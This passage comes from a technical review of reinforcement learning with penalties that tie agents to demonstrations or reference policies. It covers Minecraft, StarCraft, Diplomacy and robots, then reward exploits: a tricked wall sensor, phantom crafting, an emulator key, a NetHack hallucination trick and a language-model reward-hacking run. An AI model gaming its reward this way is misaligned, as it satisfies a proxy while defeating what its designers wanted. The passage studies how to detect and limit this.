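| Foundation model | Decaying from 0.2 | Reward near 13; reached iron ore and furnaces, but never smelted iron |
| Early-game model | Decaying from 0.2 | Reward of 25; made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
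| Early-game model | None | Stalled after 100,000 episodes at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

Without a penalty, the agent ended up making only the four items that the early-game model could already make before reinforcement learning, which are worth at most 4 points in total. This run used the best of five learning rates the researchers tried, which was almost seven times lower than in the other runs. At the standard rate, the agent did not even learn to collect logs. The researchers suspect that the penalty prevents destructive changes early on, while the value estimates are still poor.

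The agent that kept the penalty surpassed people on part of the task. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20 percent, compared with 57 and 15 percent for human players with the same goal. The humans were still far better at the last step, making the diamond pickaxe in 12 percent of their attempts.

These results show that the agent needed some penalty, but not that the penalty had to decay. Baker and colleagues do not report a full run with a constant coefficient, and each row of the table is a single training run. The evidence for decay comes from kickstarting, where constant weights failed.

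### Which departures the penalty makes expensive

The penalties in kickstarting and VPT run in the opposite direction from the KL penalty in the earlier calculations. That one averages over the agent's actions, so it is expensive for the agent to do what the reference rarely does. These two average over the reference's actions, so it is expensive to stop doing what the reference does. Take three ways in which an agent might depart from a reference policy in a single state:

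| Departure from the reference | Averaged over the reference's actions | Averaged over the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts an action from 1% to 0.001% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Takes a one-in-a-million action half the time | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| Takes an action the reference never takes half the time | 0.69 | Infinite |

The direction of the KL divergence that VPT used helps preserve skills the pretrained policy rarely uses. Suppose that policy would use a furnace 1 percent of the time when it has the materials. The divergence grows without limit as the agent's probability of doing so approaches zero, so the agent keeps the skill until it learns the skill's value. In the other direction, forgetting the furnace completely would add at most about 0.01 to the divergence.

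The same choice also makes the penalty weak against exploits, as the cloning loss was in the earlier calculations. The penalty is the same 0.69 for a clever new technique and for an exploit that no player has ever used. An engineer who reads that a system "has a KL penalty" therefore needs to know the penalty's direction as well as its coefficient.

### Games in which the penalty stayed

Baker and colleagues cite AlphaStar, an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, for the idea of a penalty towards a frozen pretrained policy. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a policy on recorded human games and then improved it by having it play against a league of other agents. They kept a KL penalty towards the original policy throughout this second stage. They also gave agents extra reward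 for following build orders from human games, which are the sequences in which players produce buildings and units.

The policy trained on human games alone played better than about 84 percent of ranked players, and the final agent played better than 99.8 percent. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the human data.

This result complicates the lesson from kickstarting. AlphaStar's goal was to win and it didn't need to play like a person, yet its designers kept the penalty on, and it still far outplayed most of the people it had learned from. One reason is that a constant penalty holds an agent near its reference only if the penalty is strong compared with the reward. Another is that the reference remains useful in StarCraft, because an agent that settles on one winning strategy is easy to beat once opponents adapt, and the human games contain many strategies that it would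 otherwise have to rediscover.

In Diplomacy, the penalty has a different purpose. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit rarely succeeds without support from others, so players have to cooperate with people they may later betray. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and communicate only through their moves.

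*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent for this game without any human data. It found evidence that the agent's strategy was incompatible with the strategies of agents first trained on human games. The agent had learned to play well with copies of itself, which followed different conventions from the agents trained on human games.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two players meet in a corridor. They each score 1 point if both step to their right, 1.1 if both step to their left, and nothing if they block each other. People step right 95 percent of the time. An agent that starts out equally likely to step either way and trains only against copies of itself will learn to step left, because that scores slightly more, and will average 1.1 points per meeting with its copies. With people it will average 0.055, whereas stepping right would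 have averaged 0.95.

We can add a KL penalty towards the human policy, averaged over the agent's actions and with coefficient λ. At even odds, stepping left has an advantage of 0.05 in reward, while the penalty gives stepping right an advantage of λ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94λ. The agent learns to step right if λ is above 0.017, so a very weak penalty is enough to determine which convention it learns. Once every copy steps right, stepping left earns nothing, so in this simple game the agent would keep stepping right even if the penalty were removed. Diplomacy has many interdependent conventions, and an agent without a penalty could gradually drift away from them.

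Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) put such a penalty into the agent's planning in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their algorithm for Diplomacy, piKL, plans each turn by simulating it many times. It repeatedly estimates the value Q(a) of each candidate set of orders against the moves it expects from the other players, and shifts each player's policy towards

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

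where τ is a policy cloned from human games. This is the optimum derived earlier, with λ in place of β. A large λ reproduces human play, mistakes included, and a small one produces nearly the best response to what the others are expected to do. With a suitable λ, piKL predicted human moves as well as the cloned policy did and played much better. In chess and Go, a similar penalty gave better predictions of strong players' moves than cloning alone, as well as stronger play.

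The agent needs a large λ to predict a careless opponent and a small one to choose good moves, so no single value suits both. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single value with a probability distribution. The planner assumes that each player has a private λ drawn from a distribution that everyone knows. The agent can then choose its own moves with a small λ while expecting a realistic mixture of strong and weak play from everyone else.

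They trained two versions of the agent, called Diplodocus, with different distributions of penalty strength and entered them in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both versions kept the penalty for departing from human play, and both averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games. In a rating of all the players, the version with stronger penalties came first and the one with weaker penalties came third, but the gap is too small to establish which strength is better.

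### Robots trained without a penalty

Several recent systems for robots leave the KL penalty out altogether. The policies in question usually start from imitation, and the researchers then train them further by reinforcement learning with a restraint called clipping. For each action the agent took, the program computes the ratio

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

where π_old is the policy that collected the latest attempts. Training maximizes the average of

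min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here A is the action's advantage, and the clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a good action has become 20 percent more likely in one round, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective further. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models, uses an objective of this form with no KL term.

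Clipping limits how much the policy can change in each round, but not how far it can move over many rounds, because π_old is reset each time to the policy that the last round produced. An action that the original policy took once in a million attempts could become almost certain after about 76 rounds of 20 percent increases. In Minecraft, clipping was no substitute for the KL penalty. The VPT agents all trained with clipping at ε = 0.2, but the one without a KL penalty got no further than crafting tables.

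Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, fine-tuned a navigation policy for a wheeled robot with β set to zero. The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a path of 24 waypoints. For each camera view, it proposes 16 paths. The program scores each path against a map built from the depth image, without driving the robot, and training makes the paths that score above the group's average more likely. To restrain the policy, the researchers used clipping and froze most of the network, training only the last five of its 16 decoder layers and its output layer, about 7 percent of the parameters.

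The fine-tuned policy reached its goal in 58.7 percent of tests in unfamiliar homes, compared with 52.0 percent before. Sheng and colleagues write that an ablation confirms that removing the KL penalty improves performance, and suggest that this is because the policy can adjust to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its original data. However, none of the ablation results they print comes from a run with a penalty. What they do show is how much the two replacements mattered:

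| Version | Success in unfamiliar homes |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.0% |
| All layers trained, with clipping | 52.0% (± 6.6) |
| Last five layers trained, no clipping | 55.3% (± 1.4) |
| Last two layers trained, with clipping | 57.3% (± 1.4) |
| Last five layers trained, with clipping | 58.7% (± 1.4) |

Freezing seems to have mattered more than clipping. When every layer was trainable, the average gain vanished and results varied widely between runs. A KL penalty might well have added nothing once most of the network was frozen, but no reported experiment tests this.

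Freezing layers does not always work as a replacement for a KL penalty. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026), freezing the vision-language part of a vision-language-action model and training only the part that produces movements lowered the best performance the model could reach. Success rates often peaked, levelled off and then fell towards zero.

Neither restraint measures how far the robot's behaviour has moved from the reference. The trainable layers come last, and nothing in the method stops them from learning an unusual path if it earns a higher reward, so the quality of the reward matters more. In Sheng's reward, a path loses 5 points times the share of its waypoints that lie in an obstacle, and 1 point times the share that lie in or near one. A path with one of its 24 waypoints in an obstacle therefore loses 0.25 points. A path also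 gains about 3.1 points for each metre closer it ends to the goal, so ending 8 cm closer cancels that loss. In practice, the training seems to have made the robot safer. The researchers report fewer collisions in simulation. In trials on a four-legged robot, where any collision counted as a failure, the new policy succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts and the old one in 10.

SimpleVLA-RL, whose robot learned to push a can instead of lifting it, also dropped the KL penalty and loosened the clipping. Li and colleagues raised the upper limit on r from 1.2 to 1.28 because the usual limit holds back actions that are still rare. They also made the robot's choices more random during practice and skipped groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed, since these provide no comparison to learn from. Each of these three changes raised success on a set of long simulated tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points.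 With a single demonstration per task, reinforcement learning raised success on those tasks from about 17 percent to 91.7 percent. These comparisons show that looser restraints helped, but they don't isolate the effect of dropping the KL penalty.

### Physical robots and the cost of failure

Most of this success without a penalty comes from simulators, where an agent can safely fail thousands of times. In *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a physical two-armed robot to fold polo shirts, with at most 200 practice attempts per task. A person watched each attempt and marked it a success or failure.

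Their method has no KL penalty either, but it still ties the robot to its demonstrations. For each moment of the robot's practice, the program finds similar-looking demonstrated moments and adds them to the training batch. It gives every demonstrated action an advantage of 1 and limits the advantages of the robot's own actions to between −0.8 and 0.8, so no action the robot discovers can count for more than a demonstrated one. The effect is close to a behaviour cloning loss with a constant weight, concentrated on the situations the robot currently encounters.

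| Training after the initial imitation | Shirts folded |
|---|---|
| More imitation, no reinforcement learning | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning with randomly chosen demonstrations | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning with similar demonstrations | 86% |
| The SimpleVLA-RL method | 36% |
| Pi-RL, a method that relies mainly on clipping | 71% |

Without demonstrations, a single update could give the robot new bad habits or sharply reduce its success rate. The figures are consistent with 14 attempts per method, so the best method would have folded only two more shirts than continued imitation, although its results varied little across five training runs. The drop from 71 to 21 percent is much less likely to be due to chance.

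Wang and colleagues attribute SimpleVLA-RL's poor result to its lack of a KL penalty. They also note that the method was not designed for their type of model, which may explain part of the gap. Pi-RL folded as many shirts as continued imitation did, but the robot frequently hit the table, which could have damaged its motors. The researchers suspect that the random noise Pi-RL adds to movements caused the collisions. The success rate did not reflect these collisions because a folded shirt counted as a success even if the robot had hit the table.

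Together with the earlier finding by Xu's team that removing the penalty hurt their robot's performance more than any other change, this suggests that physical robots benefit more from a lasting KL penalty than simulated ones do. A robot with only a few hundred attempts has too few to relearn what an unstable update destroys. The pattern is tentative because it comes from a handful of systems that differ in many other ways.

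### What the designer counts as success

If the score is all the designer wants, the penalty is only an aid to learning, and the engineer should remove it when it stops helping. Kickstarting fits this description well, and Minecraft mostly does, though its agent needed the penalty for far longer. The penalty can also remain useful to the end, as it did in AlphaStar. In these cases, an engineer can decide whether to keep the penalty by comparing agents' scores with and without it.

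An experiment of that kind gives the wrong answer when success also depends on how people respond. Lowering λ to zero in the corridor game raises the agent's training score from about 1 to 1.1 but ruins its score with people. The training score doesn't reflect what the other person will do. The human data do contain that information, and the agent gets it through the penalty. An engineer would have to test the agent with people, as the Diplomacy researchers did, to discover that it had become worse despite its higher training score.

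Robots that work around people need to follow human conventions, as Diplomacy agents do, even when their reward functions leave those conventions out. Sheng's reward counts progress, collisions and smoothness, but has no term for passing people on the expected side or for not startling them from behind. A KL penalty could supply such habits only if the reference policy had learned them, and the original navigation policy was trained on simulated data. Setting β to zero therefore gave up little knowledge of human conventions. If the reference had been cloned from people walking or driving among other people, setting β to zero could lose much more of that knowledge, and the robot's success rate in an empty simulated house would not reveal the loss.

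## Exploits found by agents trained with demonstrations

Researchers have described at least three agents that were trained with human demonstrations and then earned reward in a way no demonstrator had shown them. Two of them, one in a simulated 3D room and one playing an Atari game, trained without any penalty for departing from the demonstrations. The third, which played Minecraft, probably had such a penalty and still found an exploit.

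### The wall sensor

The wall-sensor bug mentioned earlier was found by R2D3, an agent that Gulcehre and colleagues trained on eight tasks, using 100 demonstrations per task from three people. In the task with the bug, the agent starts in a small room with two loose objects and a sensor on the wall. A door stays open only while one of the objects touches the sensor, and a large apple in the next room provides the reward. All the demonstrators stacked the objects so that one rested against the sensor while they walked through.

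R2D3 uses demonstrations only as replay data. Each update trains the critic on 32 short stretches of past play, each drawn from the demonstrations with a probability called the demo ratio and otherwise from the agent's own experience. R2D3 trains the critic the same way on both, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value. A demonstrated action therefore gets a high value only if it leads to reward. The agent is not penalized for choosing a different action, so no demonstration constraint was active.

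To find the best demo ratio, the team trained 120 agents, running each combination of four ratios and six tasks five times. Lower ratios did better overall. A ratio of 1/256 worked best on four of the tasks, including the stacking task. At that ratio, a stretch of demonstration appears in about one of every eight updates. Yet without demonstrations, the same agent never earned a reward on any of the eight tasks. A very small share of human data was enough to lead the agent to the reward, and didn't limit how the agent then collected it.

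The agent learned to press an object against the sensor in a precise way that left the sensor active after contact ended. Discounting favours this trick even if the agent can also stack, because the trick brings the apple sooner. In a simpler task where a single touch opened the door, the demonstrators took 280 frames on average, compared with 521 for stacking. The demonstrations probably also made the bug easier to find, because they showed the agent how to carry an object to the sensor. An agent moving at random would rarely have got far enough to trigger it.

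Gulcehre and colleagues do not say how they noticed the trick. The reward could not have revealed it, since the apple is worth the same either way, but they also published videos of their agents' behaviour. They describe the scores achieved with the trick as superhuman. They later fixed the bug and confirmed that the agent could learn to stack properly, though they give no success rate for the repaired task. This did not require constraining the agent more closely to the demonstrations.

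The paper names the task inconsistently. The main text calls it Wall Sensor Stack, but an appendix describes the same exploit under the name Wall Sensor, which elsewhere means the simpler one-touch task. The appendix also lists Wall Sensor Stack among the tasks on which R2D3 beat its demonstrators, but the main text does not. The main text may omit it because only one of the five main training runs made progress on the task, so the average over all five would be low even if the successful run outscored people.

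### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

The Minecraft agent from *Video PreTraining* earned rewards for collecting the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their builders, and reports an exploit from this project that the original paper doesn't mention. Jeff Clune co-wrote *AI Finds A Way* and also worked on the Minecraft agent.

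The exploit uses the game's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item there and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item appears in the inventory even though the game has not crafted it. The item can't be used, and no materials are consumed. The reward function checked the inventory, so the agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. Without a working table, it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, which it needed for nearly everything later in the sequence.

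According to Dharna and colleagues, this happened when reinforcement learning started from the general foundation model, but not when it started from the early-game model, which had extra practice on the opening minutes. They hypothesize that the early-game model was better at basic crafting, so it more often reached the rewards that require a real table.

The published reward values show how this could work. A real table and a phantom one each earn 1 point, but a real table also lets the agent make a wooden pickaxe for another point. Making the pickaxe took experienced players roughly 420 more frames, and the training discounted rewards by 0.1 percent per frame. If the agent always goes on to make the pickaxe, this adds about 0.66 points to the value of a real table, which is a good reason to craft one. If it succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the pickaxe adds less than 0.01 points,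 and the phantom table is quicker and saves wood.

The two starting models differed mainly in how often they used the same skills. Baker and colleagues found that training on the early-game videos led the model to make crafting tables 2.5 times as often and to craft items overall 5.5 times as often, but they saw no new skills. Neither model made wooden tools before reinforcement learning began. The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has reported a direct test of it.

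#### Whether the KL penalty was active

Baker's team applied the decaying KL penalty described earlier to every reported run that started from a model trained on human play, except for one run from the early-game model, where they removed it. If the exploit arose in the published run from the foundation model, the penalty was therefore active, and probably still near full strength because the crafting table comes early in the sequence of items.

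However, the two accounts of that run disagree. Dharna and colleagues write that fine-tuning from the foundation model failed to teach even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, but in the original paper, the agent trained from that model learned to make furnaces and mine iron ore. A player can't obtain iron ore without a pickaxe, so this agent must have made real crafting tables at least some of the time. The exploit may have come from an earlier, unpublished run, or the published agent may have used it for a while and then stopped. The original paper also explains the agent's later failure to smelt iron differently, saying that the foundation model was very unlikely to try it. The penalty was probably on when the agent learned the exploit, but this can't be confirmed from the published record.

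A KL penalty would have had trouble stopping this exploit in any case. Players often open the recipe book, click on items and close the inventory, and phantom crafting differs only in closing the inventory a moment too early. If the reference policy would close it at that moment 2 percent of the time and the agent does so 50 percent of the time, the divergence in that frame is about 0.6, averaged over the reference's actions as in this project. An episode has 12,000 frames and the agent needs the trick in only a few of them, so the exploit would add little to the episode's total divergence.

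If the penalty was on, the choice of reference policy mattered as well as the penalty's strength. The runs from the two models used the same reward, starting coefficient and decay, but only one model led to the exploit. This comparison doesn't show that the early-game reference prevented the exploit, because each agent also started from its reference policy. Better crafting habits at the start could explain the difference even if the penalty had no effect.

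Neither account says how the team spotted the phantom items or whether it fixed the reward function. Starting from the early-game model avoided the problem, but Baker and colleagues give another reason for choosing it. The early-game model eventually scored slightly higher than a model trained on recordings of people building houses, and it showed signs of learning to smelt iron.

### The key in Montezuma's Revenge

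In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores chambers, collecting keys and diamonds while avoiding traps. An agent pressing buttons at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) dealt with this sparse reward by choosing where each practice game begins.

They recorded one demonstration of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, and reached a score of 71,500. At first the agent started every practice game near the end of the recording. Once at least 20 percent of its attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score on the remaining part, the program moved the starting point a little earlier, repeating this until the agent played from the beginning. The agent trained only on the game score, with no penalty for acting differently from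 the demonstrator. The demonstration determined where practice began, and this constraint loosened as the agent met the score threshold at each starting point, much like the progress triggers described earlier.

Starting from demonstrated states greatly reduces the exploration an agent needs. Suppose a reward requires N correct choices in a row, with two options each time and a wrong choice ending the attempt. An agent playing at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to find the reward, or about a million when N is 20. If the agent starts one choice away from the reward, and the starting point moves back one choice only after the agent has learned the current one, it needs on the order of N² steps, or about 400. Exploits close to the demonstrator's route also become easier to find, because many practice games begin near them.

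The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes. It mostly followed the demonstrated route but picked up more diamonds. It also found that a key it needed would reappear after enough time, and used this to continue differently from the demonstrator.

The project's documents describe the key's return differently. Salimans and Chen call it "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". According to the description published with the code, OpenAI's *atari reset*, the agent learned to "exploit a flaw in the emulator", the software that runs the old console game on a modern computer. Waiting for the key is good play if it also returns on an original console, but exploits a bug if it returns only in the emulator. Salimans and Chen report no test on a console, and they presented the score as the best published result without changing anything.

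OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), a blog post about the same project, presents the freedom to deviate from the demonstration as an advantage of the method, because an agent that optimizes the score directly can find solutions the demonstrator never considered. The re-appearing key is one example, whether it is a feature or a flaw.

### Innovation or exploit

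The robot in *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li and colleagues) also learned a behavior absent from its demonstrations, pushing a can instead of lifting it. This may well have been a legitimate improvement, but phantom crafting was not, so novelty alone can't distinguish an exploit from an improvement.

An agent's distance from human behaviour is not a reliable guide to whether it has found an exploit. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, played a move in the second game that broke the conventions human players learn. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the project, recalls that some players thought the program's human operator had made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, and people now study it. Phantom crafting departs much less from human play, since it differs from ordinary Minecraft play only in the timing of one key press.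 A limit on distance from human behaviour could therefore block AlphaGo's move while still allowing an agent to make the useless table by phantom crafting.

A better criterion is whether the designer would still count the result as a success after learning how the agent achieved it. Go is an easy case because winning under the rules is the whole objective, so a strange winning move leaves nothing out. In the other cases, the reward recorded one thing and the designers may have wanted something more:

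| Behaviour | What the reward recorded | What the designers may have wanted | A check that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking the wall sensor | Reaching the apple | Stacking two objects | Fix the sensor and train again |
| Phantom crafting | A table in the inventory | A table that works | Try to make a pickaxe with it |
| Using the re-appearing key | Game score | Good play under the game's rules | Repeat the moves on an original console |
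| Pushing the can | The can's position | A can moved without spilling or damage | Repeat with an open, full can |

Whether an exploit is a problem can depend on why the designer set the task. Gulcehre's team built the stacking task to test whether an agent could learn a long sequence of steps with objects, and the sensor trick skips part of that sequence. The trick would be acceptable to someone who only wanted the door open. Phantom crafting is a failure for almost any purpose because it prevents the agent from reaching the later items, which also reduces the agent's own proxy reward in the long run.

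Results from *Montezuma's Revenge* suggest that fragility would be a poor way to recognize exploits, even though tricking a sensor takes a precise movement. When Salimans and Chen made the game repeat the agent's last action a quarter of the time, the agent's average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000. With random actions 1 percent of the time, it fell to 8,400. Most of the original score came from ordinary play, so the legitimate part of the strategy was fragile too.

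Dharna and colleagues write that the same optimization process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. Someone has to tell the two apart, for instance by watching the behaviour or testing whether the result is useful.

### How often exploits occur

These cases show that exploits happen, but not how often. Dharna and colleagues gathered new stories by asking researchers for occasions when AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". This finds instructive examples but leaves out training runs in which nothing surprising happened. Published papers can have the opposite bias, because they may not mention exploits that occurred. The account of phantom crafting, for example, appeared four years after the paper on the agent itself. Other exploits may never have been noticed.

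Even a careful count of exploits for one training method might not apply to another. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent that was rewarded for reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed appearance at every step, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the reward function recorded a success. The agent reached a success rate of 40 percent, and the researchers discovered the trick only when they examined its games.

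Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding this exploit. The NetHack agent had no demonstrations, but it received extra reward based on a language model's judgment of what counts as progress in the game. The researchers suspect this guidance helped it search more effectively and so reach rarer parts of the game. Demonstrations can have a similar effect, as they probably did with the wall sensor. A method that explores better may find exploits that weaker methods miss, even when the reward function stays the same.

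### Whether a constraint would have stopped them

It is also unclear what a lasting demonstration constraint would have done in these cases. Gulcehre and colleagues did not train an R2D3 agent with an imitation penalty on the flawed task. Behaviour cloning alone never learned to stack, so it offers no useful comparison. A penalty might have kept the agent stacking. But the sensor trick also consists of ordinary actions, such as holding an object, turning it and moving it forward, so a penalty on individual actions might have totalled very little.

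For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Salimans and Chen list the scores of two agents that stayed closer to human play. One learned to reach the same states as a player in a YouTube video and scored 41,098. The other combined Q-learning with imitation of demonstrated actions and scored 29,384. Both scored lower than the agent without an imitation term, but they learned from different demonstrations, and Salimans and Chen don't say whether either used the re-appearing key.

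The Minecraft project comes closest to a test, since its agents were probably trained with a penalty and learned the exploit with one reference policy but not the other. But each published result comes from a single training run, and Baker and colleagues report no run from the foundation model without a penalty. A proper test would mean training many agents on the same flawed reward, with and without the constraint, and counting how many in each group learn the exploit.

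## Whether one constraint strength can allow improvement and still block exploits

Several research teams have tested demonstration constraints and similar penalties in simulators. They train an agent on a reward they know is flawed, vary how closely the agent must follow a reference policy, and score the result on the true reward, which the agent never receives. A constraint strength works if the agent earns more true reward than the reference policy. In many of the tests, at least one strength worked, but the researchers usually needed the true reward to find it.

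### Imitating only the best-scoring demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which an agent trained only on the proxy reward finds an exploit:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the pure optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish |
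| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | One point per step plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

These proxies look reasonable at first. In the human attempts at Hopper, for example, more forward lean went with better performance.

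Carey applied the quantilizer's ranking to whole attempts and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q. He compared this network with one that imitated every demonstration and with the pure optimizer.

The quantilizers beat the optimizer on all three tasks, but the comparison with plain imitation is more informative because an optimizer that fails is easy to beat. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation. Hopper quantilizers with a larger q did little better than imitation, and the quantilizers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball did somewhat worse. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which overstates the results for Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

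The results also conflict with Carey's theory, which gives a guarantee only for Video Pinball, where the part missing from the proxy can only lower the true reward. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only a sample of the demonstrators' behaviour and its network copies the selected attempts imperfectly. The sample may be the bigger problem, since the top 1 percent comes to about 38 attempts in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't even raise the proxy reward consistently, which suggests that the network never learned what made the best games better.

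### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested penalties in five environments. In the first, the agent controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The proxy reward is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward is based on commute times. Without a penalty, the agent stops a car on the on-ramp, blocking everyone behind it, so the highway traffic never has to slow down.

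The other agents set lockdown rules in a pandemic (the proxy omits political costs), give insulin to simulated diabetics (the proxy favours saving money), write text (the proxy is a small reward model and the true reward is a larger one), and water tomatoes in a small grid world, where standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.

The reference policies stand in for demonstrators, though few of them come directly from people. Laidlaw and colleagues cloned a standard model of human driving for the traffic task and an automatic insulin controller for the insulin task. For the pandemic task, they cloned a mix of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used.

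They compared penalties on the agent's actions with penalties on its occupancy measure, which is the share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The two penalties can differ greatly when a small change in behaviour has lasting effects. Suppose a single skipped insulin dose permanently takes a patient out of the healthy range, and the reference policy skips 1 percent of doses while the agent skips 2 percent. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the share of time outside the healthy range is 50 percent under the reference policy and 66 percent under the agent. The KL divergence between their actions averages about 0.001 per step, while the divergence between the states they visit is about 0.057, more than 40 times as large.

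Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on actions can't guarantee an improvement. For any penalty in a broad class that includes the KL penalty, there is a task in which some policy raises the penalized objective and lowers the true reward.

Their second comparison was between the KL divergence and the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1

Here μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the agent and the reference. The χ² divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when the agent does something the reference rarely does. If the agent spends half its time on something the reference does one time in a million, the KL divergence is 6.2 and χ² is about 250,000. The method's penalty is λ√χ², where λ has the same role as β, so the penalty in this example is about 500λ.

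Computing occupancy measures directly is infeasible in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio μ/μ₀ with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. They call the whole method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. For each kind of penalty, it uses the coefficient that gave the best true reward:

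| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | n/a | 7.07 |
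| χ² on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | n/a | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | n/a | 8.54 |

The language model's response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent and there are no separate occupancy results for it.

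Every agent without a penalty did far worse than its reference. Penalties on both states and actions beat the reference in all four environments where the researchers tried them, while penalties on actions alone achieved essentially nothing in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Except in the tomato world, the choice between KL and χ² usually mattered less than whether the penalty covered states as well as actions.

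How much improvement survived the penalty varied a lot. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the best penalty closed about 85 percent of the gap between the reference and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task it closed only 21 percent. (In the tomato world, two penalized agents outscored the agent trained on the true reward, so that agent can't have found the best policy.)

The median can also look good when one run fails. With the best KL coefficient for the language model, one of the five runs still ended in reward hacking. A judge model preferred that run's responses to the reference's only 12 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for the median run. With the χ² penalty, all five runs had win rates between 52 and 54 percent.

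### How narrow the working range is

The traffic results show what happens when the engineer picks a slightly different strength. The coefficients below are for the χ² penalty, as fractions of the proxy reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The true rewards are in thousands, and the reference's is −2.28:

| Coefficient | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|
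| 1 | −1.70 | −1.85 |
| 0.5 | −1.29 | −1.38 |
| 0.2 | −50.84 | −1.15 |
| 0.1 | −62.01 | −1.35 |
| 0.05 | −60.43 | −54.35 |

With the penalty on states and actions, the best coefficient is 0.2. A coefficient five times larger loses some of the improvement but still beats the reference. One four times smaller gives a result 24 times worse than the reference. At 0.1 the median looks fine, but the standard deviation across the five runs is about 30 thousand, so some of them must have failed badly.

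Setting the coefficient too low therefore does much more harm than setting it too high, and annealing lowers it. If an agent with an annealed coefficient behaved like these agents with constant coefficients, halving the coefficient twice would take it from the best result in the table to a disastrous one.

In the pandemic task, the median run with a χ² penalty on states beat the reference over a fifty-fold range of coefficients, although runs varied widely with the weakest penalties in that range. A χ² penalty on actions didn't beat the reference at any of the seven coefficients tried.

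### Choosing the strength without the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a rule for the coefficient from r, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the reference policy's behaviour. Let g be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. The gain in true reward, divided by its own standard deviation, is then at least

(g − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r

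provided that the agent never does anything the reference never does. Maximizing this expression is the same as using the penalty λ√χ² with λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. A strong correlation allows a weak penalty. If training makes the expression positive, the true reward has gone up. This isn't always possible, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which a policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

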